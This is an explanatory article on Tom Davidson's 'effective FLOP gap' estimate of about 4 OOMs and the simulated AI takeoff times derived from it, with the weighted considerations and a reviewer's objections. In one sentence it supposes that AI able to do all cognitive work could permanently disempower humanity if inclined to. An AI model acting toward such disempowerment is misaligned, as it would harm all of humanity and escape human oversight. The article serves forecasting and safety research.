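# Tom Davidson's effective FLOP gap: how much more compute separates AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them

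## What the effective FLOP gap measures

The effective FLOP gap is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that could automate all of the world's cognitive work than to train AI that could automate a fifth of it. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated the gap in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He guessed that training the stronger AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the weaker one, a difference of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). He then simulated how long the world would take to cross that gap and got a median of about three years.

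Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelming, but they disagree about where it starts. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Davidson looks at the period before that, from AI that falls short of humans but already has huge effects to AI that matches them, because he thinks there is more disagreement about it. If this period is short, there would be less time to study systems resembling the dangerous ones, and it would be easier for one company or country to get far ahead.

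Davidson announced a draft of the report on 23 January 2023 in a forum post with almost the same title as the later summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The finished report is dated 27 June 2023. He has since worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and then moved to the research organisation Forethought, according to its profile *Tom Davidson*. The three-year figure comes from a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, an economic growth model that the research group Epoch AI coded and put online, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

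### Effective compute

A developer can get a more capable AI by spending more on chips, by buying chips that do more for the money, or by finding algorithms that learn more from each operation. Davidson multiplies the three together:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" here means only the efficiency of training algorithms, with 2020 algorithms set at 1. If 2025 algorithms get as much out of one operation as 2020 algorithms got out of ten, then a 2025 training run of 1e25 FLOP (a 1 with 25 zeros) counts as 1e26 effective FLOP. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Better algorithms don't shrink the gap, because they reduce the physical FLOP needed to train the weaker AI and the stronger AI by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. They count as progress across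 the gap instead, because they raise the effective FLOP of a given training run.

This way of counting is convenient, but it makes the strong assumption that some amount of computing power, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with it. The formula has no terms for data or training environments. It also has none for new paradigms, because it treats all algorithmic progress as lowering a compute requirement that already existed. In the open questions at the end of the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson concedes that the historical record fits this badly in one respect. When an algorithm reaches a new capability for the first time, it often uses orders of magnitude less compute than any earlier algorithm would have needed, whereas in his formalism the requirement falls gradually. He adds that a better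 account of software progress might imply that nobody could have trained human-level AI with 2020 algorithms and the amount of compute he assumes.

He took the assumption, and most of the framework around it, from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how many FLOP it would have taken to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. By transformative AI she meant AI that raises economic growth about tenfold. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency forward to see when a training run would reach that size. Davidson applies the framework to AGI, which he defines as one or more AI systems that can together perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He considers AGI somewhat harder than transformative AI, so he added one order of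 magnitude to Cotra's median of 1e35 FLOP to get 1e36.

Bio Anchors estimates how much compute it would take to train AGI and how quickly we are approaching that amount. To model takeoff, Davidson also needed an earlier threshold, the compute required to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all of them. In the January post, Davidson described this addition as one of his two major changes to Cotra's framework, because an AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can also do some of the work of improving AI. His other change was to derive progress in chips and algorithms from research spending, which he expects to rise as AGI approaches, instead of assuming steady exponential growth. Using the same distribution over training requirements as Cotra, he got a median date for AGI of 2043, ten years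 before Cotra's 2053.

### The two ends of the gap

Both ends of the gap are percentages of cognitive tasks, so measuring it requires a definition of a task and a way to weight tasks. Davidson counts any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all knowledge work and much of manual work. A plumber's cognitive tasks, for example, include seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next. Davidson weights each task by the total pay that people earned while doing it in 2020. An hour of a surgeon's planning therefore counts for more than an hour of a clerk's filing, and a task counts for more if more people do it.

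Each task keeps its 2020 weight, so it doesn't count for less when AI makes it cheaper. Davidson acknowledges that the measure has weaknesses, since nobody has a good way to measure what percentage of tasks AI can do at a given moment, and new tasks keep appearing that had no price in 2020.

An AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it "readily", meaning that the engineering and workflow changes needed to use it would be profitable, and that an organisation could finish them within a year if it made them a priority. For example, an AI that can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a peculiar format that takes a team of people to prepare, cannot readily write presentations. Under this condition, laboratory demonstrations do not count as automation, and an AI must be more capable to reach the 20% mark than it would under a looser definition.

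Performing a task differs from automating it. An AI that could do half of all cognitive tasks would count as performing 50% of them, even if the world had only enough chips to run one copy. Automating those tasks also requires enough computing power to run the copies that would replace everyone now doing them. If people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only when it can write more than a billion equally good ones a day.

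Davidson uses both notions. He defines the gap by performance, comparing the compute needed to *train* two AIs, but his three-year figure is the time between two automation milestones, "could readily automate 20%" and "could readily automate 100%". The switch makes little difference in most of his simulations. On his central assumptions, a world with the chips to train AGI at 1e36 FLOP could run something like ten trillion copies of it, which would be enough to do the work. If training AGI takes much less compute, that surplus disappears, and AI could be able to perform every task some time before there were enough copies to take them all over.

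Davidson largely sets aside price. At the time, renting enough chips to match a standard estimate of the human brain's processing speed cost about $10 an hour, and he expected the price to fall.

Davidson calls the choice of 20% as the gap's starting point fairly arbitrary. AI could pass 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, which would reveal little about its general ability. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so starting there would miss much of the takeoff. He makes a rough estimate that automating 20% of tasks would be worth $10 trillion a year, since world GDP was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it paid for human labor. The figure is a little high because many tasks have a physical component that this kind of AI would leave to people, and a little low because AI would probably produce more than the workers it replaced. Elsewhere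 in the full report, he estimates the gain if everyone freed from the automated fifth moved to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks would have 25% more labor, and GDP would rise by something like $20 trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, which hardly matters for such a rough milestone. In 2023 Davidson took the AI market to be worth between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, which suggested to him that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

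All these milestones concern what AI *could* do if organisations chose to use it. Regulation, caution and slowness can hold back its actual effects. In the January post, Davidson guessed that if AI stays under human control, its deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, while the underlying capability would take about three.

At the upper end of the gap, AI could collectively replace all human cognitive output. Davidson thinks that by this point AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it were inclined to, which is much of why he is interested in how long AI takes to get there.

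### From distance to time

With both ends fixed, the calculation is the one for any journey:

takeoff time = effective FLOP gap ÷ growth rate of effective compute

Effective compute is the product of three quantities, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, as long as these are instantaneous rates (the kind that compound continuously).

In an example with numbers chosen only for illustration, Davidson supposes that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP and training some weaker AI would take 1e30. The gap is then 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of a million. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%. These are instantaneous rates, so they add up to 110%, and effective compute multiplies by e^1.1, or about 3, every year. Crossing the gap takes 12.6 years, since e^(1.1 × 12.6) is about 1 million. Treating 110% as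 ordinary yearly growth, a multiplication by 2.1, would give more than 18 years.

In the example, effective compute grows by just under half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. A gap of 4 OOMs would take 8.4 years to cross at that pace, and 11 to 15 years at the growth rates Cotra projected in Bio Anchors. Davidson's median of about three years is shorter partly because growth speeds up in his simulation as investment rises and AI takes over more of the research that improves AI.

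### Beyond the gap

The gap ends at human-level AI and does not cover superintelligence, which Davidson defines as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at practically all cognitive tasks. He doesn't estimate how many OOMs separate the two, but he says the step would probably take less than a year unless people deliberately slow down, which he thinks they should. He argues for this forecast separately from the 4-OOM estimate and says it was not his main focus.

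Davidson's main reason is that AGI would suddenly increase the supply of researchers. He estimated in 2023 that human researchers alone were doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. Whoever trained AGI could run enough copies to multiply the labor going into software research more than tenfold, and the copies would not need sleep or holidays. He expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less.

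The full report supports this with a rough calculation. Davidson assumes that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. Because ideas get harder to find, he assumes the effort needed rises a hundredfold by the time of AGI, to 4 million researcher-years. He also assumes that AGI took 1e32 FLOP to train over four months, and that its developers then use a tenth of the same chips to run AI researchers. If each needs 1e16 operations a second, they can run 100 million. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks for the first doubling. Davidson writes "~1 months" and warns against trusting the exact numbers, but even if the estimate were several times too low, the doubling would take well under a year.

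Reaching superintelligence would take more than one fast doubling of software efficiency, so it matters a lot whether later doublings come faster or slower. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. If each doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, progress speeds up even without new chips, which Davidson calls a software-only singularity. If it yields less, each doubling takes longer than the last. Using data on image recognition, he put the chance of a software-only singularity at about 50%, counting only efficiency gains. He raised that to 85% to allow for capability gains, then lowered it to 65% for two possible bottlenecks. He expects such a singularity to last for 2 or 3 orders of magnitude of improvement. Even if doublings slow down, he expects a burst of rapid progress because so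 much new labor arrives at once. He adds that physical computing power may also be growing very quickly by then, since AI short of human level would have spent several years helping to design chips and run the factories that make them.

Both bottlenecks concern physical compute. AI research needs experiments, and a hundred million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips may have to wait for results, or for a months-long training run to finish. Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on having ever more hardware to adapt them to, in which case it would slow once the hardware stopped growing. Davidson also cautions that software improvements may have become much harder to find by the time AGI arrives. If AGI needs less than about 1e28 FLOP to train, its developers may not have enough chips to run a large research force. New chips need physical experiments and new factories, and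 earlier AI may have reached the chip industry too late to speed it up. He still expects superintelligence within a year, though his confidence varies between documents. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes this only as "more likely than not".

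## How Davidson estimated the size of the gap

Davidson explains the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared progress in AI to a rising tide. The land represents everything people can do with their minds. Arithmetic and chess are on low ground, already under water, while science and art are high up. Each task takes up an area of land proportional to its weight, and the gap is how much more effective compute it takes to raise the water from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it.

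In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates the size of the gap from eight considerations, weighting each from 1 to 5, because nobody can measure it directly. He regards it as the most important and uncertain input to takeoff speed after the AGI training requirement.

### Upper limits

As long as existing AI can't do 20% of tasks, the gap must be smaller than the distance from existing AI to AGI. When Davidson did this work, in July 2022, the largest training run had used about 3e24 FLOP. He believed this was the run that produced PaLM, a Google language model. His median requirement for AGI, 1e36 FLOP, is 11.5 OOMs more, which the full report rounds to 12. Davidson's summary gives the limit as 7.5 OOMs, which doesn't follow from the two figures printed beside it. Of his eight considerations, he gives this limit the highest weight, 5. It matters most if AGI requires relatively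 little compute. With a requirement of 1e30 FLOP, for example, the gap could be no more than 5.5 OOMs.

A second limit (weight 3) comes from how far the AI of 2022 was from the 20% mark. Davidson had read papers on how performance grows with scale and had tried OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He judged that even a training run of about 1e27 FLOP, 300 times larger than PaLM's, would not produce AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. That leaves a gap of at most 9 OOMs.

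Davidson also tried extrapolating from revenue. Market estimates suggested that the economic value of AI was doubling about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold over the same period. If the AI of 2022 could already have added $500 billion a year to the economy, that would correspond to about 1% of cognitive tasks. Getting to 20% would then take a little more than four doublings, and so a little more than 4 OOMs of compute. Davidson estimates that this puts the 20% mark at over 3e28 FLOP, which would leave a gap of at most 7.5 OOMs. He doesn't know how reliable the market estimates are, and the relation between compute and revenue could easily change. Overall, he thinks the 20% mark should be above 1e27 FLOP and probably above 1e28.

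### Evidence for a wide gap

Some tasks give AI quick feedback, while others take a long time to show whether an attempt went well. Bio Anchors captures this with "horizon length", the average amount of data a model must process before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For models of the same size, training compute rises in proportion to horizon length. If a horizon of one second were enough for the first 20% of tasks and AGI needed a horizon of one year, the gap would be at least 7.5 OOMs, because a year has about 30 million seconds. Davidson expects a smaller difference, something like ten seconds versus a month, which still gives about 5 OOMs. He gives this evidence a weight of only 2, because the concept's usefulness is debatable and he doesn't know whether AI at the two ends of the gap would need very different horizons.

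Davidson puts more weight (4) on how much the compute requirement varies between kinds of work. AI has an advantage where training data is plentiful, where memorising a lot of information helps, or where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It also never sleeps or gets bored. It is at a disadvantage where a task demands very high reliability, as driving does, or where it must apply what it learned in simulation to the physical world. AI could therefore take over the work that suits it with far less training than the rest would require.

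Davidson used *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post by Lukas Finnveden, to estimate the gap. Finnveden took the benchmark scores that the paper introducing GPT-3 reported for eight language models of different sizes, and projected how larger models would score. In his linear projection, the last benchmark to pass 90% needs about 4 orders of magnitude more training compute than the first. With S-shaped curves, the difference is about 5 orders of magnitude.

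Davidson then lowered the figure to 3 OOMs because newer training methods get more out of each FLOP, particularly "Chinchilla" scaling, which increases a model's size and training data in proportion. He next added 2 OOMs because researchers pick benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, which narrows the range of difficulty, and because paid work is much more varied than language tests. This gives a best guess of 5 OOMs, though the 2 he added are a tentative allowance not based on measurement.

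Comparing AlphaStar with GPT-1 suggests that the spread could be wider still. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters, and GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT, had 117 million. Training AlphaStar took about 2e23 FLOP and training GPT-1 about 1e19, a difference of 4 OOMs. AlphaStar used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and Davidson thinks that such systems generally take several OOMs more compute to train than language models of the same size. If some valuable tasks require this kind of training and others don't, the gap should exceed 4 OOMs. Part of the difference probably comes from AlphaStar's longer horizon, so this evidence overlaps with the argument about horizon length. Davidson concludes from the variation between domains as a whole that the gap is more than 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 5, and that 8 is plausible.

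He also looks at how much compute it takes to improve within a single domain (weight 3). GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson adds a factor of 3 for better algorithms, for a total of about 2.5 OOMs. His "extremely rough sense" is that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. That would require 5 OOMs, or 4 with more efficient scaling.

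The game of Go gives a lower estimate. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo, so the gap is four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Since intermediate amateurs are rarely paid to play, the gap can instead be measured from just below professional level, which reduces the estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs.

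Davidson says he gives more weight to the Go comparison than to the GPT one because it measures AI against people of known strength. His estimate is still closer to the GPT figure, with a soft lower bound of more than 4 OOMs and a very tentative best guess of 5. His reason is that Go is just one game, and crossing the human range in every paid task will be much harder for AI than crossing it in one.

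### Evidence for a narrow gap

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains suggests that a modest increase in size can make a large difference to ability. A human brain performs perhaps three times as many operations per second as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If this roughly tenfold difference is enough to go from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, the gap under Chinchilla scaling is 2 OOMs, because a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data and so takes 100 times the compute to train. Comparing the compute each brain uses over a lifetime of learning instead gives a gap of about 1 OOM, since chimpanzees and humans learn for about the same length of time.

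The same reasoning applied to rats gives 4 to 6 OOMs, but that estimate depends on the assumption that rats could do a fifth of human cognitive work if evolution had selected them for it. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. His best guess from the animal comparisons is 3 OOMs, though he considers 1 plausible, and he gives this evidence a weight of 2.

Differences between people lead to a similar argument (weight 3), which Davidson largely took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. After a few hours with studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. He assumes that a 10% larger AI model would gain as much, and works out what a tenfold increase would do:

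- A tenfold increase equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, since ln(10) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 24.
- At 4.5 points each, 24 increases add about 110 IQ points.
- A model ten times larger needs 10 × 10 = 100 times the training compute, which is 2 OOMs.

A gain of 110 IQ points would be a rise from 45 to 155. Davidson's intuition is that this would cross the whole gap, from AI that can do less than 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do practically all of them.

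The gap could be smaller than the original estimate of 2 OOMs. People with bigger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a model ten times larger might need only ten times the training compute, or 1 OOM. Measuring the gap from an IQ of 70 to an IQ of 125 also halves the original estimate to 1 OOM, and making both changes reduces it to 0.5 OOM. Davidson settles on about 1 OOM for the calculation.

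Davidson admits that this calculation is "extrapolating heroically". Human brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten, and a correlation between people need not hold for machines. The calculation also treats ability as a single scale, yet a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI that is far worse than people at most things might therefore still do a good deal of paid work. It would then reach the 20% mark with less compute, which would make the gap wider. For this reason, Davidson raises his IQ-based best guess to 2 or 3 OOMs.

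His last consideration (weight 4) is that businesses may find it hard to hand part of a job over to AI. He cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but that getting the benefit usually means redesigning the job. In Davidson's toy example, there are 100 small tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and using AI for part of a job is impractical until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the small tasks one by one in random order, it can do about 89 of the 100, on average, before it takes over any part of a given job. By then it is close to being able to do the whole job and most others.

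The definition of "readily" strengthens this argument, because it gives organisations only a year to adapt. If AI took many decades to cross the gap, organisations could gradually rearrange their work around less capable systems, but Davidson's framework suggests that crossing even a large gap would take less than 20 years. The reasoning is a little circular, since a fast takeoff is a reason to assume a smaller gap, which makes takeoff faster still. Davidson doesn't quantify the effect, saying only that it makes the gap somewhat, and perhaps significantly, smaller than he would otherwise have thought.

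### The central estimate

| Consideration | What Davidson infers about the gap | Weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Less than about 11.5 OOMs at his median | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Less than about 9 OOMs at his median | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2, or more if AGI needs very large amounts of compute |
| Variation between domains | More than 3 OOMs; best guess 5; 8 plausible | 4 |
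| Progress within a domain | More than 4 OOMs; best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOMs; 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2–3 OOMs; 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Barriers to partial automation | Smaller, by an unstated amount | 4 |

Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, based partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of these figures, and he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. As a rough check, if we take horizon length as 5 OOMs and IQ as 2.5, the weighted average of the five considerations with their own estimates is 4.2. Davidson chose the weights himself, and most of the entries include large adjustments by judgment, so the average is not a statistical fit.

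Davidson finds a gap of less than about 2 OOMs hard to reconcile with how AI's abilities have grown with compute, and with the likelihood that AI will be much better suited to some tasks than others. A gap much above 5 OOMs seems to him to conflict with the evidence from chimpanzees and IQ. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a slightly lower median of 3 to 4 OOMs.

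Davidson's estimate of the gap rises with the compute AGI needs. If AGI needed only 1e30 FLOP, a gap of 4 OOMs would put the 20% mark at 1e26 FLOP, about 30 times the largest training run of 2022. Davidson considers that too low, so his best guess falls to 2 or 3 OOMs. If AGI needed 1e38 FLOP or more, he would guess 5 or 6, because he would expect AGI to require training with long horizons, while AI trained with short horizons could still do a lot of valuable work. His simulations exclude large gaps when AGI needs relatively little compute, which lowers their median gap to about 3.3 OOMs.

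### A reviewer's objections

One reviewer of the draft called the gap "probably the most important input" to Davidson's model and considered the flaws in the evidence for it serious. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer first objects to using evidence from a single domain, such as Go. The gap depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others, and progress at Go is weak evidence of that. AI has already passed the best humans in many domains but has barely started on others. The range of human skill at one game can overstate the gap, because only the very best players make a living from it, or understate the gap, because it leaves out every other kind of work.

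This is a good objection to the reasoning, but removing the within-domain evidence lowers the weighted average only from 4.2 to about 4.0 OOMs.

The reviewer's second and more important objection is that several of Davidson's figures are lower bounds, so averaging them makes no sense. If one argument shows that the gap is more than 1 OOM and another shows that it is more than 3, then it is more than 3. The IQ calculation, for instance, accounts only for how much intelligence a person needs for a task. Tasks also differ in how hard they are for machines compared with people, and AI has to overcome both kinds of difficulty to automate everything. The calculation therefore gives a minimum, possibly a very loose one. The reviewer would take roughly the largest of the lower bounds and rely much more on the variation between domains.

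That could make the gap much wider. Suppose that the compute needed for reinforcement-learning tasks varies by 4 OOMs or more, as it does for language tasks, and that reinforcement learning adds another 4 OOMs. The hardest reinforcement-learning task would then need more than 8 OOMs more compute than the easiest language task, provided that tasks at both extremes have economic value.

The reviewer also doubts the biological evidence. Chimpanzees and humans have similar minds, so a chimpanzee with a growing brain would probably catch up with humans at most things at about the same time. AI is built differently and will probably be useful in many fields long before it surpasses people in all of them. The reviewer sees no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data, and would therefore halve the IQ estimate of 2 OOMs. Davidson's alternative calculation gives the same result.

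Davidson concedes much of this. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the comparisons with animals and between people underestimate the gap because they ignore AI's uneven strengths. In his January forum post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he adds that most of the evidence for a small gap has this problem, and that his one-dimensional model predicts a faster takeoff as a result. But he had already raised the estimates from animals and IQ before averaging them, and he gave variation between domains the most weight of the considerations that yield an estimate. The dispute is therefore partly about whether he raised the low estimates enough.

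The reviewer's rule of taking the largest lower bound works only if the bounds are sound. If they are shaky, it favours whichever one is most overestimated. The reviewer also measures from the easiest useful task to the hardest, whereas Davidson starts counting only once AI can do 20% of tasks, so some of the reviewer's 8 OOMs would fall before Davidson's starting point. The benchmark evidence, which the reviewer finds most compelling, gives a lower bound of 3 OOMs, and that is consistent with Davidson's best guess of 4. The horizon argument would rule out 4 only if AGI needs much longer horizons than AI at the 20% mark. The objections weaken the bottom of Davidson's range more than his best guess, because the case for a gap of 1 or 2 OOMs depends heavily on evidence from brains.

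The difficulty of automating part of a job could still justify a small gap, but the reviewer questions whether a smaller gap is the right way to represent that difficulty. Delays in reorganising work and a small difference in difficulty would both shorten the time between 20% and 100% of tasks, but AI progress might follow a very different course in each case. The reviewer therefore suggests modeling the delays directly, unless Davidson can show that a smaller gap is a good approximation.

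## How much the modeled takeoff time depends on the gap

To convert the gap into years, Davidson first estimates how long it would take to cross if developers used AI only for demonstrations, so that it contributed nothing to its own improvement and human investment drove all the progress. He expects that investment to grow much faster once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic value. His model sets this wake-up at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, so the faster growth has already begun by the time AI can do 20% of them.

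### Investment alone

After the wake-up, four quantities grow in this toy model:

- The world's supply of chips grows at 22% a year. Davidson guesses this from the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions production in wartime and the time it takes to build a chip factory.
- The share of those chips that goes to the largest training run grows at about 72% a year until it reaches a ceiling.
- FLOP per dollar doubles about every three years at first, and faster later.
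- Software efficiency grows at 31% a year, which means a doubling every 2.2 years.

Hardware progress accelerates slowly at first because it depends on cumulative research spending, with each doubling of the total producing about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. After the wake-up, annual spending grows at 17%, up from about 5%, but past spending makes up most of the total, so the total's growth rate takes about eight years to reach even 10%.

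At first, the effective compute of the largest run rises by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the chip share hits its ceiling, the pace drops to about 0.4. (Davidson describes the rise in the chip share as a tripling every year, but a continuous rate of 72% is only a doubling, and 0.7 OOMs a year fits the slower pace better.)

In his central case there is room to raise the chip share by about 1 OOM, which takes about three years. The other three quantities add roughly another OOM in the meantime. After three years, then, the largest run is about 2 OOMs bigger, and a gap of 2 OOMs is already closed. A gap of 4 OOMs still has 2 to go, and at 0.4 OOMs a year those take another five years, for a total of about eight. For gaps of 2 OOMs or more, the arithmetic comes down to:

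crossing time ≈ (gap − 1) ÷ 0.4

This gives a takeoff time of 2.5 years for a gap of 2 OOMs, 7.5 years for 4 OOMs and 17.5 years for 8 OOMs. Halving the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 cuts the time by two thirds, because the quick OOM from the chip share covers half of a 2-OOM gap but only a quarter of a 4-OOM gap.

So the modeled takeoff time depends a lot on how much the largest training run's share of the world's chips can still grow. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a single run in 2022 could realistically have used at most 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of what the world's chips could do in a year. That was 3 to 4 OOMs more than the largest actual run used. Davidson expected this gap to shrink to only 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030, because he thought spending on the largest runs would grow about 400-fold while the supply of chips grew about fivefold.

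If the gap is 2 OOMs or less and there is still room to scale up training runs by at least 2 OOMs, one company could buy most of a chipmaker's output for a year, train a model with 100 times as much compute as anyone before, and cross the whole gap at once. Scaling up training runs early would prevent this by using up that room before AI became very capable. Davidson doesn't recommend this, partly because it might also trigger the wake-up early and bring AGI forward by many years.

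### The feedback loop

The Full Takeoff Model includes factors that the toy model leaves out, some of which make crossing the gap take longer. For example, better chip designs take time to reach production, and each year's new chips only add to an existing stock. With these obstacles but still no help from AI, crossing the gap takes about 12 years according to Davidson's summary, or 14.0 according to an appendix to the full report.

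The model then lets AI do some of the work. At each time step, it goes through the same loop:

1. It multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts this into the percentage of tasks that AI can perform, using a curve that it derives from the gap. In the best-guess scenario, 1e32 effective FLOP corresponds to 20% and 1e36 to 100%.
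3. If there are enough chips to run the AI, it takes over those tasks in three areas: the general economy, hardware research and software research.
4. People move to the tasks that remain, so the economy produces more and research goes faster.
5. The larger economy pays for more chips, while research improves both chips and algorithms. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, and AI can perform more tasks.

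The size of the boost depends on how much AI has automated. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can put twice as much work into the other half, and output doubles as long as AI keeps up on its own half. Output rises further if AI does far more work on its half than people did, but the tasks left to people limit this gain. Under Davidson's guess about the strength of this bottleneck, output rises at most eightfold in total. Automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is 1.25 to 2 times at 20% automation, and 4 to 64 times at 75%.

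The same formula applies to research, where the effect of AI multiplies the effect of extra human investment. If each would double the research effort on its own, together they quadruple it.

When AI begins to cross the gap, automation contributes less to progress than rising investment does. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that automation becomes significant for software and hardware progress once AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, and for spending on chips at about 45%. Progress then accelerates sharply. In the median results of Davidson's simulations, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. FLOP per dollar doubles at almost the same rates.

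Physical equipment limits the loop because some tasks in the model need machines, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The need for computing power to run experiments limits software research in much the same way.

When the model includes the automation loop, crossing the gap takes 5 years in the best-guess scenario. Davidson summarizes the effect of automation as a speed-up of about 2.5 times, but the effect varies widely between the scenarios in his appendix. In one with long AGI timelines, automation shortens the crossing from 63.6 years to 15.7, a factor of four. In a conservative version of the medium-timeline scenario, it shortens the crossing from 46.5 years to 27.0, a factor of 1.7.

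### Ten thousand simulations

These crossing times depend on single guesses for dozens of uncertain quantities. Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis to see how that uncertainty affects the results, using 10,000 simulations, each with a different random set of inputs. He gave most parameters a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, he sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that equal ratios are equally likely. He drew the AGI training requirement from his adjusted version of the Bio Anchors distribution.

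Davidson correlated some of the parameters, so a higher AGI training requirement tends to come with a wider gap and slower growth in investment. He suspects that he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes.

Some randomly drawn combinations of inputs, such as a wide gap with a low AGI requirement, would put the 20% mark within reach of existing AI. Davidson therefore redrew any set of inputs implying that existing AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. He kept the AGI requirement the same when redrawing, because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for how far off transformative AI seemed to be. Redrawing only the other parameters lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

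The smaller gap reduces the median takeoff time from 5 years to about 4. The same change has a similar effect in the toy model, where it cuts the crossing time by a little under a quarter. Allowing for the possibility that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy reduces the median further, to about 3 years. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in general, it might already do 40% of the tasks in AI research.

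| Percentile | Takeoff time, main simulation (years) | Takeoff time, median AGI requirement of 1e31 FLOP (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson's main text gives 11 years for the 90th percentile of takeoff time in the main simulation, slightly less than the figure in his table. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the website that hosts the simulation, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in Davidson's summary.

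The simulated takeoff times exclude runs in which AI can't automate all cognitive tasks by 2100, which make up 10% to 20% of runs in the main simulation. The excluded runs probably contain many of the slowest takeoffs, so counting them would raise the upper end of the range of takeoff times.

Davidson's own view has the same median but a wider spread. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. In that case AI would cross even a wide gap very quickly. He sees about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human range, worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also expects takeoff to be about 30% longer in general, because the model ignores the time it takes to gather data, deploy AI and move people to new work.

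### How much of the spread comes from the gap

Davidson also varied the parameters one at a time, moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value. The AGI training requirement affected takeoff speed most, and the gap came second. The penalty for running research in parallel (how much progress falls short of doubling when research effort doubles) and the returns to software research came next.

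The effects of the top two parameters are hard to separate because a low AGI requirement also limits the gap. It also means that AI reaches the 20% mark sooner, when the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. That leaves more room to raise the share quickly. When Davidson lowers the median requirement from 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP, the median takeoff falls from 2.9 years to 1.7, partly because the gaps are smaller.

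His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three simple cases for estimating the gap's share. The last column below shows how long each crossing would take if the speed stayed at its median.

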